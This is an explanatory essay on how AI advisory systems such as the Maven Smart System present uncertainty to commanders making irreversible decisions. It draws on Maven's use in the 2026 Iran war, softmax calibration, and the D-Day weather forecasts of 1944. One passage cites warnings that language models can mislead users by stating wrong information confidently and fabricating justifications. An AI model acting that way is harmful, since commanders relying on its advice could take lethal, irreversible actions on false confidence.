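# How AI advisory systems should present uncertainty to commanders making irreversible decisions

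## AI advice to commanders and the terms for uncertainty

An AI advisory system is software that gives a military commander forecasts, assessments or recommendations but leaves the decision to a person. Military writers usually call it an AI decision-support system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists the current uses of such systems as telling friendly forces from hostile ones, spotting patterns, predicting, generating courses of action, routing supplies, and deciding which casualties to treat first. Ukraine uses several to query battlefield sensor data, and Israel used two, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza.

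An AI system's advice to a commander is always uncertain to some degree, and it sometimes arrives minutes before an irreversible action. Deciding how the system should express that uncertainty involves statistics, wording, screen design, and how people treat numbers under pressure.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented example is the US Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first to sort through drone video. Google left the project in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

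Maven combines many intelligence feeds on one map. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models scan live satellite or drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target, and a person reviews the label. Once the user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike from the same screen and then watch its effects.

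Since late 2024 Maven has also included a language model, at first Anthropic's Claude. A former Maven technology chief quoted by CSIS says language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and work out possible responses, which extends the system from describing the battlefield to forecasting. Accounts differ on how much the language model does. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that coordinates other modules and does not itself recommend targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of targets ranked by strategic importance. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic over the company's limits on military use and has recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to replace it.

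Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In October the Marine Corps made it available to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). In November the Pentagon renamed the office in charge of Maven the "Super Intelligence Office" but did not give it a new mission, according to *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (Military AI, 2026).

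### Its use in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026. US officials have publicly described some of Maven's role in the American campaign. Adm. Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generates courses of action for it. In September, Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

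These statements are all about speed and volume. There is very little information about the quality of the advice. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven has made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. Air Force Times repeats Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are too old to describe the current software.

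The most discussed case is the strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war. It killed at least 157 people, according to Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm. Press accounts of the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry say the building had once belonged to an adjacent Iranian military base. It was fenced off from the base some time between 2013 and 2016, but according to the same accounts, American intelligence records missed the change.

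What AI advice contributed to the Minab school strike is known only through unnamed sources, whose accounts differ. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. In May, Klare called AI's role unclear. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg investigation, whose sources said that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. CNN's sources, as relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, said that the targeting platform displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that staff ignored them to save time. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

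These accounts can all be true. People failed to update a record, software based a recommendation on it, and other people took the recommendation to be more reliable than the record.

### When a decision cannot be undone

A decision is irreversible if nobody can undo it without unacceptable losses. A brigade that has crossed a river can cross back, but if it would lose half its vehicles doing so, the crossing is irreversible in practice. Whether a decision is irreversible also depends more on its timing than on the type of action. A commander can recall an aircraft until it releases its weapon, so the irreversible decision comes at the release rather than at take-off.

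The consequences of delay can be irreversible too. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an invented case. The software presents a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level, sourcing and an estimate of harm to nearby civilians for each. An analyst picks a target and gets strike options that keep that harm low. Then new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move. Only the assets already overhead can reach it in time, and their munition has a larger blast radius. The commander can now accept more danger to civilians or risk losing the target, and perhaps neither outcome can be undone. The Allied commanders who heard conflicting weather forecasts in June 1944 faced a similar problem, since missing the right tides meant waiting about two weeks for the next ones.

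"Wait" is a recommendation like any other, so software that treats it as the safe default already favors one option. Waiting helps only if information that could change the choice will arrive before the option closes. Besides a probability, the commander therefore needs to know when the order can no longer be recalled, when the opportunity ends, and when the next useful observation is due.

### Four things the advice may have to convey

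Suppose a brigade commander holds a bridge that engineers have rigged with charges. An enemy column is approaching, and if it crosses before dawn, it will be behind the brigade. Blowing the bridge would stop the column but also cut off a friendly battalion on the far bank, and nobody could rebuild the bridge that week. The advisory system displays a 70% chance that the column will try to cross before dawn.

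That number is a **likelihood**, the probability that a stated event will happen. It is meaningful only because the event and the deadline are both specified.

**Analytic confidence** is how solid the basis of the estimate is. The same 70% might rest on a single drone pass six hours ago, or on a continuous radar track that intercepted radio traffic confirms. If it rests on the drone pass, one fresh picture could push it to 20% or to 95%, so the commander has a good reason to send another drone if there is time. With the radar track, another look would probably change little.

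The 70% may also be an average that conceals **disagreement between models**. A model that works from road speeds and fuel might give 90%, while a model trained on this enemy's past behaviour gives 50%. A commander who would blow the bridge at 90% and hold it at 50% has to work out which model deserves more weight in this case, but the display would look the same if both models had given 70%.

The hardest thing to convey is **ignorance that no model has captured**. Suppose two models both assume that a bridge is the only way across a river, but a local farmer knows of a ford two kilometres upstream that is passable in a dry summer. If the enemy also knows of the ford, blowing the bridge strands the friendly battalion without stopping the enemy. More drone passes over the road would not reveal the ford, and agreement between the models should not reassure the commander, because both make the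 same mistake. The most the software can do is list what it assumes and what it has no data on, so that someone who knows about the ford has a reason to speak up.

Real cases of this last kind can be mundane. The Decoder reports that the US military, while using AI to pick thousands of targets, missed a note recording that one of them was a school, so information that somebody had never reached the target list. Other gaps are harder to close. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts "What will the enemy do?" among the questions whose uncertainty no system can fully remove. It also separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. The bridge example involves both kinds of prediction, and the road-speed model gives a sound basis for estimating when the column *could* arrive but no basis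 for judging whether its commander wants to cross.

### What a raw confidence score measures

Many classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) attach a number to their output, such as "tank, 0.91". This number is often not a likelihood, though it looks like one, and it is not any of the other three things either.

A typical classifier computes an internal score *z* for each label it has, and then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, with a formula called softmax:

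*p*(label *i*) = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

An image classifier might give the labels tank, truck and launcher internal scores of 4, 1 and 1. The softmax formula then gives tank 0.91. If every internal score is halved, to 2, 0.5 and 0.5, tank is still the top label, but its number drops to 0.69. If the same halving applied to every image, the classifier would pick the same labels and make the same mistakes. The number depends on the scale of the internal scores, which is a by-product of training, and nothing in the formula ties that scale to how often the label is right.

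The formula also cannot leave an object unclassified. The three scores must add up to one, so even a school bus is scored as a tank, truck or launcher, and one of those scores may be high. Each score comes from a single model, so it does not reflect disagreement between models. Unless the image's age is an input, the same picture gets the same score whether it was taken this morning or in 2013.

Even a score that matches the error rate perfectly may not cover everything the commander needs to know. Shabibi describes a strike in October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who says they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. Maven had correctly detected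 a vehicle, but even a high score for that detection could not have established who was inside.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, but the same claim can be phrased in many ways, and the probability of one phrasing is not the probability that the claim is true. The model can also write "I am 90% sure", but it generates that sentence by the same process as the rest of its answer, so the figure needs checking too. CSET warns that language models can mislead users by presenting incorrect information confidently and by fabricating justifications.

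**Calibration**, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes, makes a score usable as a likelihood. A system is calibrated if, over many cases, the events it gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, argues that calibration and similar indicators help least when the output concerns the future. An operator can check the label "tank" against the sensor image, but nobody can check a recommended plan in advance. Even the outcome doesn't settle whether the advice was good, since a plan that failed may have been the best one available.

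Pfaff's claim is too broad as stated. Weather forecasts are also about the future, yet forecasters regularly check their calibration, because it either rains or it doesn't and they make another forecast the next day. The claim does hold for outputs that seldom recur and never have a clear outcome, which include most judgements of enemy intent and most recommended courses of action.

### Trust in the advice, and the shortage of direct evidence

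Commanders can misuse even well-expressed advice in two ways. **Automation bias** is following a machine's advice when the available evidence shows it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. **Algorithm aversion** is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues illustrate aversion with the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew was under extreme stress and overrode the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

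Very few studies test real commanders making irreversible decisions with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues call the existing evidence on how militaries interact with AI limited, and their own experiment is among the closest to such a test. It gave a hypothetical target-identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes and earned them a small amount of course credit. The cadets handled the advice better than comparable members of the public, but they were not yet commanders, and their answers had no irreversible consequences.

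The evidence has to come from neighbouring fields. Weather and flood forecasters have long records of probabilities checked against outcomes, and officials must rely on their forecasts when ordering costly evacuations. Intelligence services have struggled for decades to establish what readers understand by words like "likely". Laboratory experiments can change one feature of a display and measure the effect on people's choices, though the participants usually have nothing to lose. The weather evidence is the richest, but it doesn't cover deception, which matters a great deal in war because an enemy commander can feed false signals to the sensors on which the advice depends.

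## The D-Day weather forecasts of June 1944

In early June 1944, General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander, had to choose which morning to land an army in Normandy. His choice depended on a weather forecast. Three teams of meteorologists worked on the forecast and often disagreed, and one man combined their views into the advice Eisenhower heard.

A commander advised by several AI models would be in a position similar to Eisenhower's. His forecasters used different methods on much the same data, their advice reached him through a single channel, and nobody could take back the order once the troops were ashore. One large difference is that the forecasters argued by telephone for hours before each briefing and sometimes changed their minds or simply gave way, so their final views were not independent.

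### What the planners asked for

The planners first wanted five consecutive fine, calm days. There was no hope of that in a century of weather records, according to Lawrence Hogben, one of the six forecasters, who described the episode fifty years later in the *London Review of Books*. So the planners settled for one quiet day, with moderate winds and seas at worst and not too much cloud, followed by three more quiet days. The parachutists needed a late full moon, and the first troops had to land at dawn, about three hours before high tide, to clear mines and obstacles from the beach. Only 5, 6, 19 and 20 June met these moon and tide requirements, though some accounts add 7 June.

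Each service also had its own weather limits, according to Lapsed Historian, a history site that draws on the memoir of Eisenhower's chief meteorologist, James Stagg. The navy wanted wind no stronger than Force 3, a gentle breeze, on shore and Force 4 at sea, because anything more could swamp the flat-bottomed landing craft. Heavy bombers ideally needed a cloud ceiling of at least 11,000 feet. Paratroopers could not jump in winds above 20 mph.

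Hogben and his colleagues put the odds against suitable weather on any one of the four dates at 13 to 1, a chance of about 7%. Stagg's diary records odds of at least fifty to one against meeting even a majority of the requirements, and several hundred to one against meeting all of them. Hogben's estimate probably refers to the planners' reduced requirements, and Stagg's to everything the services had asked for. On either estimate, ideal weather was very unlikely, and the commanders would have to decide which of their own limits they were willing to break.

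### Three teams and a chairman

Irving Krick and Ben Holzman of the California Institute of Technology forecast for the US Army Air Forces at a centre code-named Widewing, on the edge of London. Krick used an analogue method, which Pfeffer describes in an article for the Warfare History Network. The Americans searched a catalogue of forty years of daily weather charts, sorted by type, for the day that most resembled the present one, and forecast the weather that had followed it. Krick trusted the results up to five days ahead, but Stagg did not because he believed no two weather situations were ever exactly alike.

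C.K.M. Douglas and Sverre Petterssen were forecasters for the Met Office, the British weather service, at Dunstable, north of London. They predicted where existing pressure systems would move, partly from measurements of the upper winds that steer them, which were Petterssen's speciality. Douglas, who had been a forecaster since the First World War, thought there was no scientific basis for predicting the weather more than 48 hours ahead, and sometimes not even 24.

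Geoffrey Wolfe and Hogben forecast for the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy. According to Ogden (2001), in *Meteorological Services Leading to D-Day*, they were willing to predict five days ahead, but neither Stagg nor his deputy could find out how they did it. Ogden had been a Met Office forecaster and accuses Hogben of keeping an old feud alive, so he is not a neutral judge of the Admiralty. Hogben himself said that all six men drew pressure maps for the coming days and then relied on hunch and experience.

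All three teams drew their weather maps from the same observations, including decoded German ones. *D-Day Analyses* (2014), a study by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, points out that few observations came from the central North Atlantic. The storms were crossing that area, so different methods could not make up for the missing observations.

Stagg chaired the telephone conferences and briefed the commanders. He was a geophysicist with little forecasting experience. Ogden says the head of the Met Office chose him for his character and his ability to work under pressure, expecting British and American advice to conflict. Stagg had no staff to draw charts, so he had to use the forecasting teams' charts. His American deputy, Colonel Donald Yates, also ran Widewing, so he was responsible for one of the forecasts he was helping to judge.

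Accounts differ on why the teams worked in three places. Hogben says the planners feared that loud Americans would shout down mild British civil servants. Scientific American's *How the success of D-Day hinged on a weather forecast* gives the risk of bombing as the reason.

### The May trials

Eisenhower tested his forecasters before the real D-Day decision. Each Monday, Stagg forecast the week's weather for an imaginary D-Day that Thursday, and Eisenhower made a practice decision. The following Monday, Stagg reported how the forecast had turned out.

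Stagg's British deputy, Squadron Leader Robinson, compared the five-day forecasts with the actual weather and found that they got rapidly worse over the third, fourth and fifth days. Repeating the day-two forecast for each of those days would have been at least as accurate. The two-day forecasts were much better. Hogben counts 18 forecasts of suitable invasion weather that were substantially correct, and concludes that the decision had to rest on forecasts made one and a half to two days ahead.

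The trials were useful because they stopped Eisenhower from relying on five-day forecasts, which he badly wanted. But they were an easier test than they appear, because May 1944 was mostly fine and anyone who predicts fine weather every day of such a month will score well. Eighteen correct forecasts of good weather are therefore weak evidence that the same forecasters could predict a change, and Hogben doesn't say how many two-day forecasts failed. According to Pfeffer, Stagg also considered forecasts reliable for two or three days in stable weather but for only about one day when the weather was complicated.

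### The postponement, 1 to 4 June

By Thursday 1 June the fine spell was ending. Forecasters at Widewing expected high pressure over the Azores to keep the Atlantic storms north of the Channel, but those at Dunstable expected the high to weaken and the storms to reach the Channel. On Friday a weather station at Blacksod Point, on the west coast of Ireland, reported falling pressure. The Dunstable forecasters took the reading as a warning, while those at Widewing thought it was faulty or an outlier.

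Stagg did not tell Eisenhower about the split. Yates thought that the general should know, and the two men argued about it on the way to Friday morning's briefing until Stagg overruled his deputy. General Harold Bull, of Eisenhower's staff, had already urged Stagg to settle any dispute beforehand. In his memoir Stagg justifies his silence by saying that Eisenhower had big enough problems of his own. He also admits that he wondered whether he believed Dunstable because of the evidence or out of habit, since they were old colleagues. That evening the Admiralty moved part of the way towards Widewing's view, which left Stagg siding with the minority. He told Eisenhower that it was still impossible to be sure about D-Day but that the signs were getting worse.

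By the evening of Saturday 3 June the Admiralty had switched back, and the teams were two to one against landing on the 5th. Shortly before the 9:30 briefing, Air Chief Marshal Arthur Tedder, Eisenhower's deputy, took Stagg aside. Tedder had seen Widewing's optimistic charts on a visit there that morning and wanted to know what was going on. Stagg admitted that he had been toning down Widewing's contributions.

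Stagg then told the commanders to expect winds of up to Force 5 and low cloud over the Channel through the 4th and 5th. Eisenhower asked whether Stagg might be more optimistic the next day. "No, sir," Stagg replied. He said the picture had been finely balanced but had now tipped to the unfavourable side, and the tip was "too big to be overbalanced overnight". *D Day*, a chapter of the official history of the Royal Air Force, quotes this explanation from Stagg's diary, though it seems to date the meeting a day too early.

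As the forecasters were leaving, Tedder asked whether all the centres agreed with what he had just heard. Stagg said they did. This was true only in the sense that Krick and Holzman had promised to back whatever Stagg advised, even if they disagreed with it, after Yates pleaded with them the night before.

Tedder also asked, at one of the briefings, how much confidence the forecast deserved. Persson, in *Right for the Wrong Reason?*, a study of the telephone transcripts and the German weather charts, regards that question as the part of the story most familiar to forecasters today. Whether the teams agreed is a separate question, since people can agree on thin evidence. Stagg answered Tedder's question fairly well with his remark about the balance, because he told Eisenhower that a few more hours of observations would probably not improve the forecast enough to allow a landing on the 5th.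 He answered it badly when he assured them that the forecasters were unanimous, because this hid the disagreement from the only people in the room who had thought to ask about it.

At about 4:15 on Sunday morning Stagg repeated the forecast, although the sky was almost clear. General Bernard Montgomery, who would command the landing, wanted to go anyway. The air commanders said their part of the plan could not work. Two hours before the main body was due to sail, Eisenhower postponed the invasion by 24 hours. One convoy of 247 vessels missed the recall signal and was halfway to France before two destroyers turned it round.

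### The order to go, 4 and 5 June

The Atlantic weather changed quickly on Sunday, just as the data got worse. Faulty readings from one weather ship left an uncertainty of up to twenty millibars in a critical area. That is a very large error on a chart where the forecasters drew a line for every three or four millibars.

All three teams believed that the low-pressure system near Scotland would move away to the north-east, but they disagreed about what would follow. On Sunday evening the Americans favoured going on Tuesday the 6th, and this time the Admiralty agreed. The Met Office hesitated. Hogben remembers Petterssen saying, "This is not the invasion weather we envisaged."

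Stagg told the commanders at 9:30 that "rapid and unexpected developments" had occurred. *OK, We'll Go* (Rives, 2014) summarises the forecast as some 36 hours of clearer skies and lighter winds, without guarantees. Admiral Bertram Ramsay, the naval commander, then said his task forces needed their orders within half an hour. If they sailed and had to turn back a second time, they could not be ready on Wednesday, and a longer delay would run into the end of the favourable tides. If the commanders had waited for one more forecast before giving any order, the Allies therefore could not have landed on Tuesday. Eisenhower had the slower ships sail provisionally and asked everyone to return before dawn. The forecast became more certain overnight, and early on Monday 5 June he made the order final.

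Stagg and Yates described their advice differently. Stagg recorded in his diary that he had promised "considerable fair to fine periods" and that it was a joy to see the commanders' relief. Yates recalled being asked for numbers. He put the chance of bombing by sight at 50-50, expected about half the paratroopers to land on target, and told the commanders that the sea would be rougher than their limits allowed. Ramsay replied that he would get the men ashore regardless. If Yates remembered correctly, his kind of advice was much more useful, because each commander could compare the forecast with his own limit and decide whether to exceed it.

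This episode calls for some caution as evidence. Rives shows that witnesses disagree about the hour of the final meeting, who attended, and whether Eisenhower sat or paced. Eisenhower himself gave several versions of the words he used to launch the invasion. The estimate for the paratroopers was also too optimistic for at least one division. Only about 1,100 of the 6,600 men of the American 101st Airborne landed on or near their drop zones, although the weather was not the only cause of the scattered drops.

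Between the order and the landing, Eisenhower wrote a short note to use if the invasion failed. In it, he wrote that he had based his decision on "the best information available" and took any blame himself.

### How good the forecast was

The storm forecast for 5 June arrived roughly on time. Ogden puts the wind on the beaches at Force 5 or 6, with complete low cloud that would have stopped both the bombing and the airborne landings. Postponement was clearly right. Krick was almost the only person to deny this afterwards, and in 1984 he still argued that an invasion on the 5th could have succeeded.

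The forecast for the 6th led to a successful landing, but the weather did not develop as the teams had expected. They had forecast a ridge of fair weather between one low moving away and another arriving. According to the American Meteorological Society, which published Persson's study, that ridge never formed. The low near Scotland weakened but moved south-east into the North Sea instead of north-east. Cloud and visibility improved, but the wind hardly dropped. Stagg had forecast winds of 12 knots or less (about 14 mph) on the beaches, but they blew at Force 4 to 5 (roughly 13 to 24 mph).

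The weather made many soldiers so seasick that they reached the beaches exhausted, according to Persson, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), and the onshore wind piled up water until the Allies lost the advantage of landing at low tide. Mass (2021), in *Remembering The Critical D-Day Forecast*, writes that the conditions also led to deaths and lost equipment, and calls them marginal but just good enough.

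The low's move south-east, which the forecasters had not foreseen, also helped the Allies. It delayed the next storm for a couple of days, so the 7th and most of the 8th were calmer than Stagg had predicted and reinforcements could land more easily. Stagg recognised this in his book. The forecasters had been too optimistic about the landing and too pessimistic about the days after it, but by luck each error was either small enough to tolerate or in the Allies' favour.

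Pfeffer writes that the weather was much as Stagg had forecast, while Persson writes that the forecasters did not predict it particularly well. They disagree mostly about what counts as a good forecast. Pfeffer's standard is enough for a commander who only wants to know whether the fleet can land, but someone deciding whether to trust the same forecasters next time should use Persson's, because a forecast that was right only through a lucky error gives little reason to expect the next one to be right.

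To test how much of this anyone could have foreseen, ECMWF researchers ran a modern computer model on the surviving observations from 1944, forecasting conditions at noon on 5 and 6 June from 36, 60 and 84 hours ahead. The 36- and 60-hour forecasts showed the storm on the 5th and were more or less right for the 6th. The 60-hour forecast for the 5th would have supported postponement if Eisenhower had had it on the afternoon of 3 June. The 84-hour forecasts were misleading for both days. For the 5th, the model showed a much weaker low and a calmer Channel, and for the 6th it made the low in the North Sea too deep, which would have cast doubt on the landing.

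The rerun built each starting picture from 24 hours of data, including observations made up to nine hours after the forecast's nominal start, which forecasters in 1944 could not have had. Its "60-hour" forecast therefore gave only about 51 hours' notice. But the rerun also lacked many upper-air measurements that nobody had yet digitised, including some that the wartime teams had. The result fits the May trials quite well. About two days was a realistic limit, and Krick had no basis for his confidence in five-day forecasts.

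### What the Germans expected

Persson found that German meteorologists were fairly well informed about the weather over the Atlantic, probably because they had decoded American analyses. This contradicts the popular explanation for the German command's surprise at the invasion, which is that its meteorologists had no Atlantic observations and so missed the break in the weather. The American Meteorological Society's summary goes further and rates the German charts and forecast for 6 June as more realistic than the Allied ones. The Germans expected less of a break than the Allies did, and the actual break was smaller than the Allies had forecast.

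The Germans erred mainly in predicting what the Allies would do. On 4 June Major Lettau, Field Marshal Erwin Rommel's chief meteorologist, said no invasion would come in the next fortnight. He reasoned that the Allies had not invaded during three spells of fine weather in May and could not count on more. In a note written the same day, quoted in Business Insider's *Here's the weather prediction that won D-Day for the Allies*, Rommel mentioned unfavourable tides and the absence of air reconnaissance. He then went home on leave.

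Lettau's inference assumed that the Allies would wait for good weather. Eisenhower was prepared to accept bad weather that was just short of impossible. A perfect chart would not have corrected that assumption, since what it concerned was how much risk an opposing commander would take. (A German weather service meteorologist named Heinz Lettau said in a 2002 interview that the Germans had seen the break. If so, the failure was even less a matter of meteorology, but the claim came nearly sixty years late.)

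### The unanimous error of 17 June

If Eisenhower had not gone on 6 June, the next suitable tides would have come on the 19th. On 17 June all three teams forecast calm weather for that date. Stagg wrote later that the situation looked ideal for starting a great invasion. On the 18th, a cold front moved rapidly down from Iceland with high pressure building behind it, and a low formed over the Mediterranean and spread north across France. Together these systems drove a north-easterly wind of Force 6 or more onto the Normandy coast from the 19th to the 22nd. The waves wrecked one of the two artificial harbours the Allies had built there and damaged the other. Eisenhower wrote to Stagg, "I thank the gods of war we went when we did," on a briefing that the Met Office's *Group Captain Sir James Stagg's Papers* dates to 21 June.

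This is the least famous of the June forecasts but the most instructive. Every sign a commander might use to judge the advice would have been good. It was a two-day forecast, the kind that had passed the May trials, and the teams did not have to compromise because the analogue method and the Met Office's methods gave the same answer. On the timetable used for the 6th, Eisenhower would have given his final order before dawn on the 18th, probably too early to see either surprise coming.

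ECMWF's rerun, which had the same advantage of slightly later data, predicted the main features of this storm up to four days ahead. The observations contained at least some of the necessary information, but none of the three methods could extract it.

| Day of landing | Widewing | Met Office | Admiralty | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June (view on the evening of the 3rd) | Go | No go | No go | Storm; landing impossible |
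| 6 June (view on the evening of the 4th) | Go | Hesitant | Go | Rough, but just good enough |
| 19 June (view on the 17th) | Calm | Calm | Calm | Destructive storm lasting days |

### Could one team have done it alone?

Hogben believes the telephone committee saved the invasion. If the Americans had had sole responsibility for the forecast, as they originally wanted, they could have sent the fleet into the storm of the 5th. If the Met Office had been solely responsible, Eisenhower might have heard "no go" for the 5th and, with nobody to argue the other side, for the 6th as well. The fleet would then have waited for the 19th, and all the forecasters would have advised it to sail that day, when a severe storm hit the Channel.

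The American half of this argument depends on why the Widewing forecasters gave way on the night of 3 June. Hogben says new observations showed the front sweeping towards the Channel and the Americans yielded unwillingly. If so, they might have postponed without any committee. Ogden says Yates persuaded them to back down, and in Lapsed Historian's retelling they were still forecasting clear weather just before the Sunday morning briefing. Krick's later defence of 5 June also suggests he had been outvoted rather than convinced. On balance, the evidence favours Hogben.

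His case against the Met Office is weaker. According to Petterssen's memoir, as summarised in *Sverre Petterssen, the Bergen School, and the Forecasts for D-Day* (Fleming, 2004), the three teams were in rare agreement by the end of 4 June. Ogden agrees that Douglas came round, with doubts mainly about the days after the landing. Both versions could be true, since the Met Office could have hesitated early in the evening and agreed later. Nobody can establish whether Douglas and Petterssen would have reached the same view without hearing the other teams.

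Hogben's team at the Admiralty forecast both days correctly. By his reasoning it could have done the job alone, but he credits the discussions as much as any ability of his own. The team had also leaned towards Widewing's view on 2 June and shared in the error of 17 June. Others who took part thought the arrangement was poor but happened to work. Petterssen had wanted all the forecasters in one place, and Yates said he would never attempt a forecast that way again.

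The quarrel over credit lasted for decades. Krick wrote in 1954 that the Americans had seen "possible" weather where the British saw none, but he left out that his team had also thought the 5th possible. About a week after D-Day, Stagg sent his superior a letter that praised the Met Office team and criticised the other two. Petterssen objected and asked that nobody single out individuals. He kept to that rule until Stagg's book appeared in 1971, when he wrote a memoir to answer it. Persson, who calls himself a neutral Swede, concludes that the analogue method's performance fell between what its supporters claimed and what its critics alleged. The method did identify the broad change in the Atlantic airflow that produced the break in the weather.

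### Why one success cannot prove a method

Widewing favoured landing on all three dates in the table. A forecaster who always recommended landing would have the same record, including the success on 6 June. That one success is not enough to tell whether Krick's catalogue of old charts contributed to it.

The merged forecast did better, but its record is still too short to judge. It was right about 5 and 6 June and wrong about 19 June. Suppose a good method gets such calls right 80% of the time, and each call is independent of the others. The probability of this sequence is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, compared with 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 for a coin toss, so the three results hardly distinguish the two. Most retellings stop at 6 June, and omitting the later failure makes the results about two and a half times as probable under the good method as under a coin toss.

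The 18 successes in May also do not settle whether the method was better than a coin toss, since a poor method would have scored nearly as well in fine weather. A longer series of forecasts made when the weather was about to change would settle the question. If the method was right 80% of the time, it would take about sixteen such forecasts, on average, to produce results twenty times as likely under that accuracy as under a coin toss.

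## Finding the probability at which the decision changes

A 25% chance of bad weather may or may not justify cancelling a landing. That depends on how harmful cancelling would be and how much worse it would be to land in a storm, and a weather model estimates neither. An AI advisory system therefore has to start by learning what the commander must decide, by when, and at what probability the decision would change.

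Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, lists the parts of such an analysis: the available actions, the events that matter, the probability of each event, and the outcome of every combination of action and event. A forecast supplies only the probabilities. The deadline for acting needs separate attention because it can depend on a different forecast from the choice of action. Hansen, Sampson and colleagues (2011) write in *Covarying TC-forced wind speed/wave height probabilities* that when a hurricane approaches a US Navy harbour, the wind determines whether the ships must put to sea, but the waves usually determine when they must leave. An adviser who forecasts only the wind could therefore correctly recommend leaving but warn the fleet too late.

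The same applies to the brigade commander with the rigged bridge, who sees a 70% chance that the enemy will cross before dawn. The staff need to know the latest time the engineers can fire the charges, and whether the commander would blow the bridge at 40% or only at 90%. If 40% is enough, another hour of refining the 70% estimate is useful only if new evidence could plausibly bring it below 40%.

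### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have a simple model for finding this threshold. Suppose a commander must either commit to a landing or cancel it. Cancelling costs *C* whatever the weather does, and *C* includes the benefit that the commander gives up by not landing. Going ahead costs nothing extra in good weather but *L* in bad weather, where *L* is larger than *C*. If *p* is the probability of bad weather, the average costs are:

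| Choice | Bad weather (probability *p*) | Good weather (probability 1 − *p*) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | *C* | *C* | *C* |
| Go ahead | *L* | 0 | *pL* |

Cancelling is better when *C* is less than *pL*. Dividing both sides by *L* gives the rule: cancel when *p* > *C*/*L*.

Suppose cancelling a landing means a loss of 20 (*C*), and going ahead in bad weather means a loss of 100 (*L*). The threshold is *C*/*L*, or 0.2, and the units don't matter because the rule uses only this ratio. If the forecast gives a 0.25 probability of bad weather, the average loss is 25 from going ahead and 20 from cancelling, so the commander should cancel.

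Cancelling is the better choice even though the weather will probably be good. A storm would cause five times as much loss as a cancellation, so a fairly small chance of one is enough to justify cancelling. A system that reported only the most likely outcome, "good weather", would lead the commander to the wrong choice. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give users of European weather forecasts an example with an even lower threshold, in which precautions that cost a tenth of the potential loss are worth taking whenever the probability of that loss exceeds 10%.

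The threshold also shows how precise the advice has to be. For this landing, a change in probability from 0.6 to 0.8 would not affect the order, but a change from 0.18 to 0.22 would reverse it. If several models disagree, the commander needs to hear about the disagreement mainly when their estimates fall on both sides of 0.2.

In June 1944, cancelling the Normandy landings meant trying again on the next suitable tides, so the harm from cancelling, *C*, depended partly on the weather two weeks later. An adviser may therefore have to forecast part of *C* as well as *p*. The rule also assumes that the probability is calibrated.

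### What waiting is worth

The rule so far doesn't cover waiting for a better forecast, which is often the option commanders want most. Suppose a better forecast will arrive in a few hours. The adviser expects a 0.6 chance that it will put the probability of bad weather at 0.05, and a 0.4 chance that it will put it at 0.55. The ships will have sailed by then, so the loss from cancelling will be 30 instead of 20.

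If the new forecast reads 0.05, the commander goes ahead, at an average cost of 5. If it reads 0.55, going ahead would cost 55 on average, so the commander cancels and pays 30. The average cost of waiting is

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 30 = 15

Waiting is therefore better than cancelling now (20) or committing now (25), although under the simple rule the commander would cancel. Cancelling later is worse than cancelling now, but the commander will probably not need to do it.

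The result depends on the loss from a late cancellation. Waiting has an expected loss of 3 plus 0.4 times that amount. If a late cancellation would lose more than 42.5, waiting is worse than the loss of 20 from cancelling now, and the commander should cancel now. If the ships cannot turn back at all, the new forecast has no use, and waiting has an expected loss of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 55 = 25, the same as committing now.

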